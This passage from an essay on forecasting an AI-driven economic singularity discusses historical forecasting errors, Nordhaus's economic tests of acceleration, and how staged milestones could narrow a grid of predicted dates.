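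Fisher and Severini trace the whole dispute to different readings of the history of technology. They argue that any forecast of transformation must take a position on three questions that science can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how much history to extrapolate from, and whether innovation will keep outpacing the obstacles to it. Progress accelerates if innovation outpaces the obstacles, while growth stays steady if the two keep pace and stagnates if innovation falls behind.

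A forecast can go badly wrong whether it assumes growth without a ceiling or an S-curve that levels off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a leading critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Neither man could have found his error from the data he had at the time.

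This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that rests on a single comparison. But Fisher and Severini go too far in treating the main questions as beyond evidence. A forecaster can check whether a machine can do 95% of remote jobs without knowing whether it is truly intelligent. Answers to the question about innovation and obstacles also imply predictions about the economy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested several of these predictions and concluded that a sharp acceleration was not near. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the work, capital's share of income should approach 100% and productivity growth should speed up beforehand, but productivity growth was slowing.

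Both measures have since moved toward an acceleration, at least in the United States, but not enough to show that one has begun. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates similar tests every month, found "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of July 2026. Such tests are better at confirming a transformation than at predicting one, because growth can look ordinary until AI can do most tasks.

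Testing each stage separately should give answers sooner. If the capability has not arrived by the end of 2030, the first row of the grid drops out, and the median of the remaining six dates falls between 2053 and 2065. If the capability arrives in 2027 but no radical change has followed by 2035, the three-year lag is wrong, leaving only 2042 and 2067 in the first row.
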